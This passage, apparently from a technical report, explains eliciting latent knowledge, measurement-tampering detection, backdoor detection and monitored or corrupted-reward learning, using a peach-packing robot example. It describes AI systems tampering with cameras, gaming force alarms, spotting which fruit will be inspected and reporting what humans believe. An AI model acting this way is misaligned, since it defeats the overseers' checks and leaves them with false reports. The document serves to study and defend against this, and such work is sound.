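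People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world, which would let them label harder cases, but this could take too much computation. Training a network to predict protein shapes, for example, may take much less computation than training one that can explain them to people. People's understanding could then lag behind what the predictor has learned, unless they used far more computation for the assistants than for the predictor. ARC wants a solution that needs only a little more computation than the original system.

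Other proposals keep the labels and penalise the human simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity should favour the translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to map each human concept to where it appears in the predictor. But the translation becomes more complicated as the predictor gets larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

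Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider a penalty on computing time more promising. The predictor has already computed what will happen, so a translator can look up the answer, while a simulator must redo the reasoning from a human point of view. This advantage could grow with the size of the predictor. It disappears if human reasoning about the training cases takes little computing time to simulate, so the training set would have to include cases that are hard to reason about. They leave this as a question for further research.

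The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited proposals from the public. It received 197 in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winning idea uses a series of imagined thefts, each slightly harder to notice than the one before. The world hardly changes from one theft to the next, so the translator's answers hardly change either. But the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe" as soon as a person would no longer notice the theft, and training could penalise such jumps.

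The objection is that continuity requires a definition of a small change in the world, and the natural definition is a small change in the predictor's internal activity. If the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small internal change that represents a large change in the world. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change sharply too. ARC had not seen a definition of continuity that avoids this problem.

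### Held-out and hypothetical sensors

The two reporters agree in training because the labels come from people watching the same video that the reporters can use. A label from a separate sensor could distinguish them. Suppose a scale sits under the pedestal, and neither the planner nor the people rating the videos ever see its reading. An engineer could look for cases where the video shows a diamond but the weight is wrong, and train the reporter to answer "stolen" in those cases.

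*Some hacky ELK ideas*, a response to ARC's report, suggests holding back entire types of data. This works best if the effort needed to fake the held-out readings is unrelated to the effort needed to fake the others. A second camera beside the first would be a poor choice, because any method of faking one camera's readings would probably fake the other's too.

Some tampering leaves every reading the same as it would have been with the diamond in place, so even a good held-out sensor labels the theft as safe. A reporter trained on those labels may learn to predict the scale instead of the diamond, for the same reason that the human simulator learns to predict people. The scale was useful because plans weren't being selected for their effect on it, but once the reporter's answers help to choose plans, the search favours plans that would also give a good reading on the scale. Roger and colleagues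 exclude held-out labels from their experiments because they want methods that work even when tampering can fool the additional measurement.

An engineer could also ask the predictor what a hypothetical camera on the far side of the pedestal would show. A predictor trained on footage from many viewpoints might be able to answer, which would let the engineer check more viewpoints without installing more cameras. However, a convincing fake diamond would look right from the far side too, and a predictor trained on only one viewpoint would have had no reason to learn what the others show.

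*Some hacky ELK ideas* adds that the readings may be identical only after the tampering. The predictor could predict the tampering from earlier readings because, in the post's words, "the predictor knows what signs to look for, and humans do not". The evidence may already be in the record, in which case the owner needs help interpreting it more than they need another sensor.

### Asking why the diamond appears

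The Alignment Research Center's later proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, avoids training a reporter. It starts from a set of cases in which the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. It then looks for an explanation of why the predictor, given its weights and these inputs, predicts such a specific pattern, in which many cameras agree on an object that stays the same over time. The next step is to check whether the same explanation applies to a new plan whose predicted video also shows the diamond. If it doesn't, something is wrong, even if nobody can identify the problem.

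The usual explanation for the picture might be that the camera records light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If someone tampers with the camera, it no longer records that light. In both cases the picture has a new cause, and the method doesn't need earlier examples of that cause.

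Let f(x) be the property of the model's output that we care about, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. Over the trusted cases, f has an average E[f] and varies around it for reasons we accept as normal. For a new input x\*, the method measures how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from those same reasons. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for unusual processing, so it can pass an odd-looking input and flag an ordinary-looking one.

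The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". Even with a definition, finding explanations in a large network might be impossible. Checking a new case against an explanation might also take too much computation, a problem that the center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses.

Unusual reasons can also be harmless. Suppose that in all the trusted cases the gripper lowered each peach into the box, and one day the robot tips the last peach in from a tray. The box looks full for a new reason, but it really is full. A detector that flagged every new reason would raise constant false alarms, so a useful one has to ignore the tray and still flag a photograph over the lens. Knowing only that both are unusual isn't enough to tell them apart.

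Roger and colleagues describe how honest plans and tampering fail differently, which might help detect tampering. When an honest plan goes wrong, the diamond disappears and all the cameras show that it is gone. When tampering goes wrong, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. So if a slightly botched version of a plan would produce inconsistent sensor readings, the plan probably involves tampering. One exception is when a robber attacks the cameras and the AI system defends them. A botched defence also produces inconsistent footage, so the test can't distinguish defending the cameras from tampering with them.

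### Four datasets with built-in tampering

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research used this idea in the first experiments on detecting measurement tampering. They built four text datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the measurements are supposed to track.

All the measurements are positive in both *real positives* and *fake positives*, but the truth is positive only in the real ones. The *trusted set* contains only easy examples in which the measurements are always right. The larger untrusted set contains harder examples, including fake positives, and its true answers are not available for training. A detector gives each example a score, and the AUROC here measures how well the scores separate real positives from fake ones.

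In the diamond dataset, each example is a short program. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond object in it, and a protector and a robber take turns acting on the program. The measurements print the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. An action might remove the diamond, add a rock that is just as hard, or change the code that describes the vault. The researchers wrote 29 types of action for the trusted programs, none of which can produce a fake positive, and 76 more for the untrusted ones.

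Most of the detection methods began by training a language model to predict the measurements, as the predictor does in the vault. The next step was to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The most successful probe learned to separate examples whose measurements contradict one another from trusted examples, without training on any labelled fake positives. The idea was that successful tampering would look similar, inside the model, to tampering that had partly failed.

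| Dataset | Measurements | Truth | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three printed properties of the vault | Is the diamond object still there? | AUROC of 0.93 for the best probe |
| Generated stories | An auditor's three checks on an AI's earnings | Did the AI earn the money? | Better than simple methods, far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Did the last condition on a list apply? | Better than simple methods, well below the ceiling |
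| Function correctness | Results of test cases | Is the program correct? | No better than simple methods |

The ceiling is the performance of a model trained on the true answers. According to the paper's summary, four methods came close to it on the diamond dataset, but according to another passage, none did.

Even with an AUROC of 0.93, a filter can reject many real successes. If the scores of real and fake positives form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95 percent of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real successes. In the untrusted training data, a fifth of the examples with all-positive measurements were fake, and this filter would cut that share to about 2 percent. An engineer willing to discard a third of the good attempts might accept that. When the researchers set thresholds without true labels, aiming to let 5 percent of the fakes through, the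 two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent.

Function correctness may have failed for two reasons. The models weren't good at predicting the test results, with an AUROC of about 0.8. And contradictory measurements don't indicate tampering there, because a faulty program that doesn't tamper with the tests also passes some and fails others.

One variant of the stories dataset produced a failure much like the human simulator. Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the best probe stopped working. They suggest that it had learned whether the auditor would find evidence, instead of whether there was any tampering. Some versions of the method that retrained the whole model reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on this variant, so the problem lay partly in how the probe was trained.

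The researchers put all the tampering into the data by hand or had GPT-4 write it into the stories. No system learned to tamper to raise its score, and the examples weren't optimized to evade the detector. The results therefore don't show how well a probe would work if engineers used it to train a policy, because the policy would then favour whatever the probe misses.

### Detectors since 2023

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wider range of detectors on a related problem. They trained models to answer correctly when the question mentioned someone like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned someone like "Bob". The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to recognise when a model used Bob's rule on hard questions.

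One of the better detectors, which also had access to unlabelled test questions, had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral 7B but only 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, the average on every subject except arithmetic was below 0.8, and often close to chance. No detector worked for all models and subjects. When the researchers replaced the two fixed names with 32, detection became harder on nearly every subject, probably because the detectors had earlier been picking up the name and not the reasoning.

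The detector for Mistral also scored 0.93 on questions where Bob's faulty rule happened to give the right answer. A test for unusual reasons is meant to flag these cases, but an owner who only wants to know whether the diamond is safe would count them as false alarms.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its loss on each input changes. If a new input relies on the same parts of the model as the trusted inputs, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. A low correlation counts as a sign of an anomaly. The method does not use the model's internal activity, because an attacker can train a model so that this activity looks normal.

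They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model to change its behaviour. In language models, their method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, including in models trained to disguise their internal activity. On a standard set of image backdoors, its defence effectiveness score averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method.

These results are much stronger than Johnston and colleagues', but a backdoor is probably easier to detect than a tampered camera. Keenan and colleagues' explanation is that a backdoor mustn't disturb the model's normal performance, so it has to rely on combinations of weights that normal inputs hardly use. A model that predicts a theft, however, may use the same knowledge of light and solid objects that it uses to predict an undisturbed diamond. The Alignment Research Center had recommended backdoors as a clean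 first test, but warned that they are much more artificial than the distinction it ultimately wants to draw. Keenan and colleagues also have early evidence that the method detects other unusual inputs, such as images unlike the training data.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved towards other work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one of its researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. ARC now works mostly on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. For one simple type of network with random inputs, ARC has an algorithm that does this more efficiently than sampling. It eventually aims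 to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the model has never done so in a test.

This still requires understanding why a network behaves as it does, and *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's returning executive director, also makes explaining that behaviour the main goal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the difficulty lies in breaking a network into parts. Current methods can identify which internal features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are, and detecting unusual mechanisms requires a definition of a single mechanism. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to those with public benchmarks.

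### What a robot's model may not represent

None of these experiments used video or a robot. To apply the methods to peaches, an engineer would first need a model that represents the hidden outcome, because a probe or reporter can't extract information the model doesn't contain.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu infer from the predictor's accuracy that it knows about the tampering. The inference works if the prediction depends on the hidden fact. Roger and colleagues chose their tasks hoping that a model would have to work out the truth to predict the measurements. They doubt that this holds for function correctness. A model can predict a test result by checking the lines of code that the test runs, without representing whether the whole program is correct.

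A video predictor for the peach robot could use the same kind of shortcut. Suppose it is trained on recordings that end when the box is full. Accurate predictions require information about how often each grip places a peach. Information about how often each grip bruises one would not improve them, because no frame it has to predict depends on the bruises. If the two grips also look the same on video apart from placement, even a perfect predictor could lack any representation of bruising.

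Now suppose some of the recordings continue for two days, until the bruises darken. To predict those later frames, the model has to learn how much damage each grip does. An honest reporter could then say, before the robot touches anything, how likely each grip is to bruise a peach. That is enough to rank the gentle grip above the firm one, even though the reporter can't say which peaches will bruise.

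The engineers could also score the robot directly on the later frames, without a reporter. Using latent knowledge instead lets them get the answer immediately, including for plans that nobody has carried out.

The Alignment Research Center expected the same difficulty in its own toy examples. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid, while two cameras report only the colour of whatever is in front of them and a pressure plate reports a weight. The post says that a model trained to predict these readings would probably also need to predict something richer, such as the full state of the grid, before it learned how the hidden parts of the world behave. For a real robot, touch readings could play this role. The model in the ViTaL experiments already predicts both fingertip sensor readings and camera images, so its training encourages it to represent contact in a way that a video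 model's training does not.

The robot's own policy is another place to look. If it receives force readings, it may represent a slip that no camera recorded. But training a policy only on placement encourages it to keep that information only as long as it affects placement. The policy may represent very well whether the robot is about to drop the peach, yet not represent at all whether it pressed too hard.

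Tampering is a more promising target than bruising in this respect because it changes what the camera will show. A model that has to predict the picture after a photograph covers the lens must represent at least that the picture will stop changing, but it needn't represent what happens to the peaches behind the photograph. So a reporter might be able to indicate that the camera is no longer reliable, but not whether the box is full.

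A model trained only on videos of table-wiping has even less evidence to learn from than one trained on peaches, because the bacteria never become visible in any later frame. A large model that has also learned from text may represent that a cloth used on raw chicken spreads bacteria, and a person could ask it. Roger and colleagues warn that asking a language model is likely to produce what people would believe, which is the human simulator's answer. That does no harm where people understand the risk, as they do with raw chicken, but it fails where the model has detected something about the cloth or the table that people haven't.

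## Extra sensors, inspections and their limits

An extra observation can reverse the wrong preference without revealing the hidden outcome. It only has to outweigh the firm grip's lead of 0.19 points per attempt, and a force reading can do that even if it doesn't detect any bruises.

### A force alarm

Suppose the engineers put a force sensor in the gripper and set an alarm for hard squeezes. Because of noise, the alarm fires on 5 percent of gentle grips. It fires on a share d of firm ones. A peach now earns 1 point only if it is in the box and the alarm stayed silent. If the alarm is equally likely whether or not the peach slips, the gentle grip scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 per attempt and the firm grip scores 0.99 × (1 − d). The gentle grip wins when

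d > 1 − 0.76/0.99 ≈ 0.23.

An alarm that misses three quarters of the firm grips is therefore still good enough.

A weaker alarm can still work if the penalty is larger. Suppose d is 10 percent, so the firm grip scores 0.89 under the rule above. If a packed peach with an alarm loses 3 points instead of earning nothing, the gentle grip scores 0.64 and the firm grip 0.59. In principle, some penalty works for any d above 5 percent, because no mixture of firm grips and doing nothing then produces the same observations as the gentle grip. But as d approaches 5 percent, the only penalties that work push both scores towards zero, and the robot needs a lot of data to tell them apart.

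This assumes that d stays the same during training. The robot might learn to squeeze with the edges of its fingers, where the sensor has no pad. If the alarm then fires on only 5 percent of firm grips, the firm grip scores 0.94 and training favours it again. To an engineer watching the alarm rate, the robot would seem to have become gentle.

The robot can also stop just short of the threshold. Suppose an intermediate grip places 90 percent of peaches, bruises 15 percent of those it places, and sets off the alarm as rarely as the gentle grip does. It scores 0.855, which is higher than the gentle grip's score, although its true value is 0.63 and the gentle grip's is 0.768. Its true value is still far above the firm grip's 0.198, so the alarm limits the damage even when the robot doesn't choose the best grip.

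The sensor also has to record absolute force. The readings TaRL used for its touch reward couldn't trigger such an alarm, because the program rescaled each recording by that recording's maximum.

### Force limits

A physical limit on the motor prevents squeezing regardless of the score, while a penalty works only if it outweighs what the robot gains by squeezing.

In *OMNITACTUNE*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an approach between the two. They froze robot policies that had learned from images and trained a small correction that also uses touch. Most of the reward measures progress towards the goal, and a person awards a point for success. But if the markers on the touch sensor's soft pad shift too far on average, the program gives a large negative reward and resets the robot.

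After 40 to 80 minutes of practice, the corrected policies succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of attempts at four real tasks, such as inserting a charger, compared with 5 to 40 percent for the original policies. The new method averaged 93.75 percent after training, while an existing correction method without touch averaged 37.5 percent. These success rates show that a robot can learn well under such a limit, but they don't measure how much damage the limit prevented.

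A limit on force doesn't prevent every bruise on a peach, and it does nothing about germs. Five newtons over a square centimetre is a pressure of 50 kilopascals, but over a fifth of that area it is 250. The robot can also bruise the peach by dropping it from higher up. And the engineers have to choose the limit using fruit that they have stored for several days, because the harvested tomatoes developed bruises at forces well below those that caused visible damage at once.

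### Checking some of the fruit later

Suppose there is no force sensor. Instead, someone checks a random fraction q of the packed peaches two days later, and every bruise they find costs the robot c points. The average scores per attempt are then

gentle grip: 0.8 × (1 − 0.02qc)

firm grip: 0.99 × (1 − 0.4qc).

The gentle grip scores higher when 0.38qc > 0.19, which means qc > 0.5. If inspectors check 10 percent of the peaches, the penalty must be more than 5 points.

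A penalty just above that threshold ranks these two grips correctly but can still misrank others. With q = 0.1 and c = 6, for example, the intermediate grip scores 0.82, higher than the gentle grip's 0.79. The engineers can avoid this by making the expected penalty, qc, equal to the harm. A bruised peach is worth 2 points less than a sound one, so qc should be 2, which gives c = 20 for a 10 percent inspection rate. The three grips then score 0.768, 0.63 and 0.198 on average, which are their true values. The same holds for any grip the robot tries later, because the inspection detects bruises whatever their cause.

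The robot must not be able to detect which peaches the inspectors will check. If a sticker marks them before packing, the robot can use the gentle grip on the marked 10 percent and the firm grip on the rest. Its average score is then 0.94, higher than if it used the gentle grip on every peach, but its true value is 0.26.

The first inspection report can also correct a judge who believes that fruit is fine if it looks fine. But an overall bruising rate only recalibrates the judge's scores. To prefer the right grip, the judge needs separate results for each grip and a way to tell which grip the robot used.

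### Delay, rare harms and destructive tests

A robot that makes 5,000 attempts a day will make 10,000 before the inspectors find the first bruise it caused. If it switched to the firm grip at the start, by then it will have lost 0.57 points per attempt, for a total loss equal to the value of 5,700 sound peaches.

Delay can also weaken the penalty, because reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per attempt, a penalty that arrives 10,000 attempts later has practically no effect. The engineers therefore have to add the penalty to the attempt that caused the bruise, so they need to record which attempt packed which peach.

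Rare harms take far more inspections to detect. Suppose a dirty gripper contaminates one box in 10,000 and inspectors test 10 percent of boxes. On average, they will find one contaminated box per 100,000 handled, and the robot must handle about 300,000 before they have a 95 percent chance of finding any. Even if 1,000 tests in a row find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. It is usually better to check for a more common cause of the harm, such as the robot failing to clean its gripper between boxes.

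Checking fewer peaches has the same effect on ordinary bruises. If only 1 percent of peaches are inspected, the penalty has to be 200 points to match the harm, and a gentle robot incurs it once in 5,000 packed peaches. The average score is still right, but if a robot learned from only a few thousand attempts, its scores would mostly reflect luck.

Some tests destroy what they measure. If inspectors cut open 10 percent of the packed peaches, the gentle robot's true value drops from 0.768 to 0.69. They also can't find out whether a peach they cut open on Wednesday would have rotted by Friday. The light-pattern imaging from the grasp-force study avoids both problems, though someone would first have to compare its results with cut fruit.

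### A few costly checks and many cheap ones

When good labels are expensive, an engineer has to decide how much of the budget to spend on them. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice with language models that classify text. Their good labels were the true answers, and their cheap ones came from a much smaller model and cost a tenth as much. They trained the larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones.

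The best split depended on the budget, measured in the price of one good label:

- Up to 64, it was best to buy only cheap labels.
- From 256 to 512, a large number of cheap labels and some good ones did better than either kind alone.
- From 1,024, it was best to buy only good labels.

Cheap labels helped because they were right more often than not, so they improved the model until it had learned all it could from them. Camera labels for peaches reliably show whether a peach is in the box, but they give no evidence of which packed peaches are bruised, so buying more of them never improves a bruise detector.

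Combining the two kinds of label can still give a good estimate of the grip's true value. Camera labels for 10,000 gentle attempts give the placement rate to within about 1 percentage point, and cutting open 200 of the packed peaches gives the bruising rate to within about 2 points. Cutting open 200 peaches packed with the firm grip would be plenty to distinguish a bruising rate of 40 percent from one of 2 percent.

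Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the examples where the model was least certain, which helped slightly at a budget of 257. A model given only the final frame is equally uncertain about every packed peach, so its uncertainty can't guide the choice of which ones to cut open. It could guide that choice if the model also had a force reading.

Mallen and Belrose's experiments cover only yes-or-no questions about text, and they expect further difficulties in reinforcement learning. For a robot, one obvious difficulty is that training changes which grips it uses, so the engineers have to keep buying costly labels.

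### Rewards that are sometimes hidden

Inspection shows the robot the correct reward on some attempts and nothing on the others. The theory of *monitored Markov decision processes* describes this situation by adding a *monitor* to the usual model of an agent and its environment. The environment produces a reward at every step, and the monitor shows the agent either the true reward or a blank. The agent's goal is to maximise the total reward, including rewards it never sees, minus any penalty for monitoring. Its actions can affect what the monitor shows. For example, the peach robot might send a peach for inspection at a penalty of 0.2 points.

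When the camera shows a neat box, an observation-based reward gives a full score, even if nobody has checked the condition of the peaches. A truthful monitor would return a blank for each unchecked peach, which is much safer than a wrong number. The theory therefore helps with missing information only after someone has recognised that it is missing.

An agent may have to take an action that looks wasteful in order to see a reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, give the example of a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent always gets the value of a coin it picks up, but it sees that value only if it has pushed a button, and pushing the button reduces its total reward. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button.

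Many learning methods explore by optimism, assuming an action is excellent until its results show otherwise. In the corridor, an optimistic agent takes the nearby coin and sees a blank. The blank doesn't correct its high estimate, so it takes the same coin again. It never pushes the button, because pushing carries a penalty and the agent already expects an excellent reward without it.

Parisi and colleagues propose a method that separates exploring from earning reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. After t steps, if the least-tried combination has a count of N and log(t)/N is above a set threshold, the agent goes and tries that combination. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. A separate set of learned values guides the agent to the combination it wants to try. These values depend only on how to get there, so hidden rewards can't distort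 them.

Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent explores less and less often and ends up with the best policy. The proof assumes that it can get from any situation to any other and that every reward is visible under some condition. In small grid worlds with several kinds of monitor, only their method found the best policy in the great majority of runs in every setting. Hiding half of the non-zero rewards at random was enough to make optimistic exploration fail.

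A real robot that explores by trying everything repeatedly will do some damage, because it will sometimes squeeze a peach as hard as its motor allows. That is acceptable if there are a few dozen spare peaches, but not if the robot is handling a patient's arm.

Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm handles these by counting unseen rewards as the lowest possible value. An agent that did this from the start would avoid the actions that could reveal those rewards, so the algorithm spends some episodes only on looking for rewards it hasn't yet seen. In the others, it tries to do as well as possible under the worst-case assumption.

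The algorithm beat the method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 benchmarks and roughly tied on the other five. In another test, some cells had a reward of −10 that was always hidden. The older method kept entering these cells because it never corrected its random initial estimate of their value, while the new algorithm learned to avoid them.

The algorithm still worked when the monitor showed rewards only 5 percent of the time, but it learned much more slowly. Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how many steps the agent spends on clearly inferior behaviour, proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. Halving the inspection rate can therefore double the limit. A result for a simpler problem suggests that no algorithm can do much better. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor works reduced the number of steps by 30 percent on average. A packing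 plant could easily provide this information, since its engineers choose the inspection rate.

### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

People judge an unchecked peach by similar peaches that someone did check, rather than assuming the worst. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses points for overwatering or spilling water on the floor. A neural network learns to predict the reward from the cases in which the robot saw it, and the robot trains on these predictions.

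In the first experiment, the robot could give up 0.2 points at any step to see its reward. When the researchers treated hidden rewards as zero, the robot did this at every step. When they discarded the steps with hidden rewards, it did this whenever it watered a plant. It learned to water properly and to stop giving up points only when they used the predicted rewards.

In the second experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. It learned to water the plants in both halves about equally well. In theory this problem has no solution, because nothing the robot could see ruled out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot succeeded because the plants on the right were like those on the left.

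The researchers then put cacti in the right half and deducted a point each time the robot watered one, without showing the robot the deduction. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often as the others.

Training the robot to be cautious reduced this kind of mistake. In a third room, the robot could see the rewards for ordinary plants and cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. The researchers trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points, then repeatedly drew ten and improved the robot's policy according to the most pessimistic of them. The original robot had watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, though this varied a lot between runs. The cautious robot watered that type about a fifth as often, and it watered ordinary plants more often than the original had.

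This kind of caution depends on the networks disagreeing, which they tend to do about inputs unlike their training data. If they receive only the final frame, a bruised peach looks exactly like the sound ones they trained on, so all 500 would confidently predict a good reward. If they also receive the grip force from an extra sensor, and the inspectors have so far checked only gently packed peaches, the networks may well disagree about firm grips.

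### Evidence from outside the situation

In the theory of monitoring, a visible reward is always correct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies rewards that may be false. Each state has a true reward and an observed one, and in a *corrupt* state the two can differ. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then shows the maximum reading.

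They prove that the problem is hopeless without further assumptions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every possible world then has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, but the corruption also changes so that the agent observes the same numbers. The robot therefore can't tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is false. Because an agent behaves identically in both worlds, whatever it gains in one it misses in the other, so no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half of the largest possible worst-case regret.

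Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this worse because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. Nothing outside the shower ever contradicts the reading in the shower. The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is any use. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can reach every state and one of two conditions holds for each reward:

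- The agent can observe the reward from at least one state that is known to be safe from corruption.
- The agent can observe the reward from more than 2k states, of which at most k are corrupt.

In the second case, the correct reports always outnumber the false ones. With at most one corrupt state, three are enough.

An independent inspection is a safe place in this sense, because a photograph taped over the camera lens in the packing hall doesn't change what an inspector finds in the storeroom. The held-out sensors proposed for the diamond vault follow the same principle. A detector for unusual mechanisms could help decide which boxes to send to the inspector. But the inspection is only safe if the robot can't influence the storeroom as well.

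The majority vote works only if the sources don't all fail together. Everitt and colleagues assume that most viewpoints are correct, and they note that an agent can't tell a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupted in a consistent way. Twenty cameras around a peach will all show it as sound even if its flesh is rotten, because none of them can see under the skin. Outside evidence is a remedy for tampering, but it supplies missing information only if the new source can detect what the old one couldn't.

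### Moving the camera

When something blocks a camera's view, the missing information may be visible from another angle. *Recovering the View* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated two-armed robots whose only camera sat on a third, movable arm. During each task, the program placed an obstacle between the camera and the relevant object. The robots had learned from demonstrations in which a person moved the camera until the object was visible again and then continued the task.

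The researchers measured how much moving the camera helped by comparing the share of the object visible from the new position with the share that would have been visible if the camera had stayed still. Both calculations used the same arrangement of objects, so a robot got no credit if the object itself moved into view.

| Policy | Average gain in visibility | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 34.8 percentage points | 20.3% |
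| A large pretrained robot model | 34.4 percentage points | 4.0% |

These results are for obstacles that appeared at unexpected times. The two robots recovered the view equally well, but one used it much better. The researchers' policy describes what it sees in coordinates fixed to the robot's base. When they used coordinates that moved with the camera, the gain in visibility hardly changed, but the success rate fell from 23 to 11 percent in a single training run. On a real robot with people blocking the view, their policy succeeded in 73 percent of 30 trials, compared with 43 percent for the best alternative.

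These experiments improved the robot's view, not the scorer's. A movable scoring camera could show the inside of the box when the gripper blocks the view, and it would solve the depth problem that misled the evaluators of the 2017 grasping robot. It wouldn't show bruises or germs from any angle. A robot that controlled the camera could also tamper with the scoring by choosing a flattering view, so the scorer or a separate program should choose the view instead.

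### Rewards from a simulator's state

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can compute the reward from the simulator's state without images. This avoids misreading images and supplies facts that a camera would miss, if the simulator represents them. The robot needs the reward only during training and can later work from its ordinary sensors.

When an outcome is visible, the benefit of training on the simulator's own measurement can carry over to real objects. In the drawer experiments, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer much less often on the real arm than policies trained on the visual reward model. Re-rendering the images worked about as well in those experiments, but it helps only with things the images can show.

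It is easy to simulate which drawer moved, but much harder to simulate contact. Yu and colleagues trained on a real robot because tasks that depend on contact are especially sensitive to errors in simulated movement, contact and touch. To simulate bruising, someone also has to specify how much force damages the fruit and for how long. If simulated peaches bruise at 12 newtons and real ones at 8, a robot can learn to grip at 11 newtons. The state-based reward gives that grip a perfect score because the simulated peach is unharmed, but the same grip bruises a real one.

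Engineers can reduce the risk by varying the simulated peaches' firmness and training the robot to protect the softest. They still have to pack and inspect some real peaches to know whether they varied the firmness enough.

### Lighter training

When better evidence isn't available, engineers can train less hard on the evidence they have. A strong penalty for departing from the starting policy keeps most of the original gentleness, as the calculation with β showed. Everitt and colleagues study another method, *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random from all the states with an observed reward above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest.

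This works well if falsely rewarded states are rare among the states with high observed rewards. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the agent loses no more than about 6 percent of the maximum reward. The guarantee assumes that the agent can stay in whichever state it picks and that many states have high true rewards. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can lose almost all of the maximum reward.

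Choosing at random among acceptable grips doesn't help the peach robot much because it has too few options. If it chooses between the two grips that place at least 75 percent of the peaches, its average true value is 0.48, which is better than the firm grip's 0.198 but worse than the gentle grip's 0.768. If it had 100 acceptable grips and only one caused bruises, a random choice would nearly always be harmless.

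Only some kinds of randomness have this effect. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a falsely rewarded one. An agent that adds randomness to its choice of actions nearly always ends up in the falsely rewarded state. A quantilising agent instead chooses at random between the two states, so it reaches the good one half the time.

Lighter training limits the harm from all four kinds of scoring failure, including failures nobody has noticed, but it also limits what the robot can learn from the parts of the score that are right.

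| Response | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Force alarm | Missing information | Squeezes that the sensor doesn't feel or that stay below the threshold |
| Force limit | Missing information, by removing the harmful option | Concentrated pressure, drops, germs |
| Random later inspection | Missing information, false belief | Delay, rare harms, destroyed fruit |
| Costly and cheap labels together | Misreading, missing information | Hidden outcomes still need costly labels |
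| Exploring to see rewards | Missing information that some action can reveal | Damage during exploration |
| Assuming the worst | Missing information that no action can reveal | Too much caution |
| Predicting hidden rewards | Missing information | Wrong guesses about cases that only seem similar |
| Evidence from outside | Tampering | Errors that all the sources share |
| Moving the camera | Missing information behind an obstacle | Bruises, germs, a camera the robot can misuse |
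| Simulator-state reward | Misreading, missing information | Errors in simulated contact and damage |
| Lighter training | All four, in part | Less improvement, some remaining harm |
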